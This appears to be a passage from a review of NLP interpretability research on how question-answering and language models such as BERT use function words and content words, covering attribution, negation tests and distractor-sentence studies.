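The researchers made the same changes to the test sentences and left out pairs that differed only in a function word. The models were therefore judging other parts of the sentence, and function words helped them learn to do this. About half of the benefit remained when the function words were random but in the right places. This suggests that function words help partly by marking where phrases begin or end.

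Yang and colleagues also removed the function words only at test time. Deleting them lowered accuracy more than blocking the model's attention to them, which left their positions in place. Deletion lowered accuracy most in the model trained on natural text. These tests measured knowledge of grammar in small models, so they don't show how much a question-answering model should depend on "the" or "of". But they suggest that not every high score for such a word is a fault.

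### Content words that models ignore

Changing a single word can show whether a model's answer depends on it. For example, the 2018 image model kept giving the same answer when Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical". Removing a whole class of words can't show this, because BERT's answers could depend on content words in general but not on "war" in the question about Sweden's medals.

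Mudrakarta and colleagues' own results for questions about passages suggest that models don't always ignore nouns. At least 40% of the questions in their 1,000 cases had a high-scoring noun or adjective. Misleading sentences that lacked such a word were less likely to change the model's answer, which suggests that the model was using some of these words.

Models can wrongly ignore function words too. Kalouli and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on 1,272 pairs of sentences with incompatible meanings, such as "Maria is a mother" and "Maria is not a mother". They hid a word in each sentence and compared the models' predictions for it. A model that had learned what "not" means should predict different words for the two sentences. They also checked for impossible predictions, such as "Germany" in "John was born in Berlin or in …". They conclude that the models had not properly learned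 the meanings of "not", "or", "all" and similar words.

For a question such as "Which countries did not win a medal?", a low score for "not" would be at least as worrying as a low score for "medal", but a study limited to neglected nouns would miss the low score for "not".

### Added words that mislead

The phrases that Mudrakarta and Halbe put in front of questions show that added function words can change a model's answer, but not that the model relied on function words in the original questions. A model might handle "many" correctly in "how many players" and still give a number when "many" appears in the unfamiliar phrase "in not many words".

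Content words can be just as misleading. The sentences that Jia and Liang added to passages misled models by repeating much of the question's wording, including its nouns and verbs. Random passages from Wikipedia also lowered the accuracy of a small image model. To show that function words are especially disruptive, researchers would need to compare them with content-word phrases that are equally long and irrelevant.

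*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested BERT models on questions with added filler words, which should not change the answer, and on negated questions, where the answer should change. It trained the models on five datasets, none of which fully prepared them for either change. Training a model to ignore words like "not" and "many" would help it handle the fillers but worsen its answers to negated and "how many" questions. The model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell whether "not many" describes the length of the answer or the thing the question asks about.
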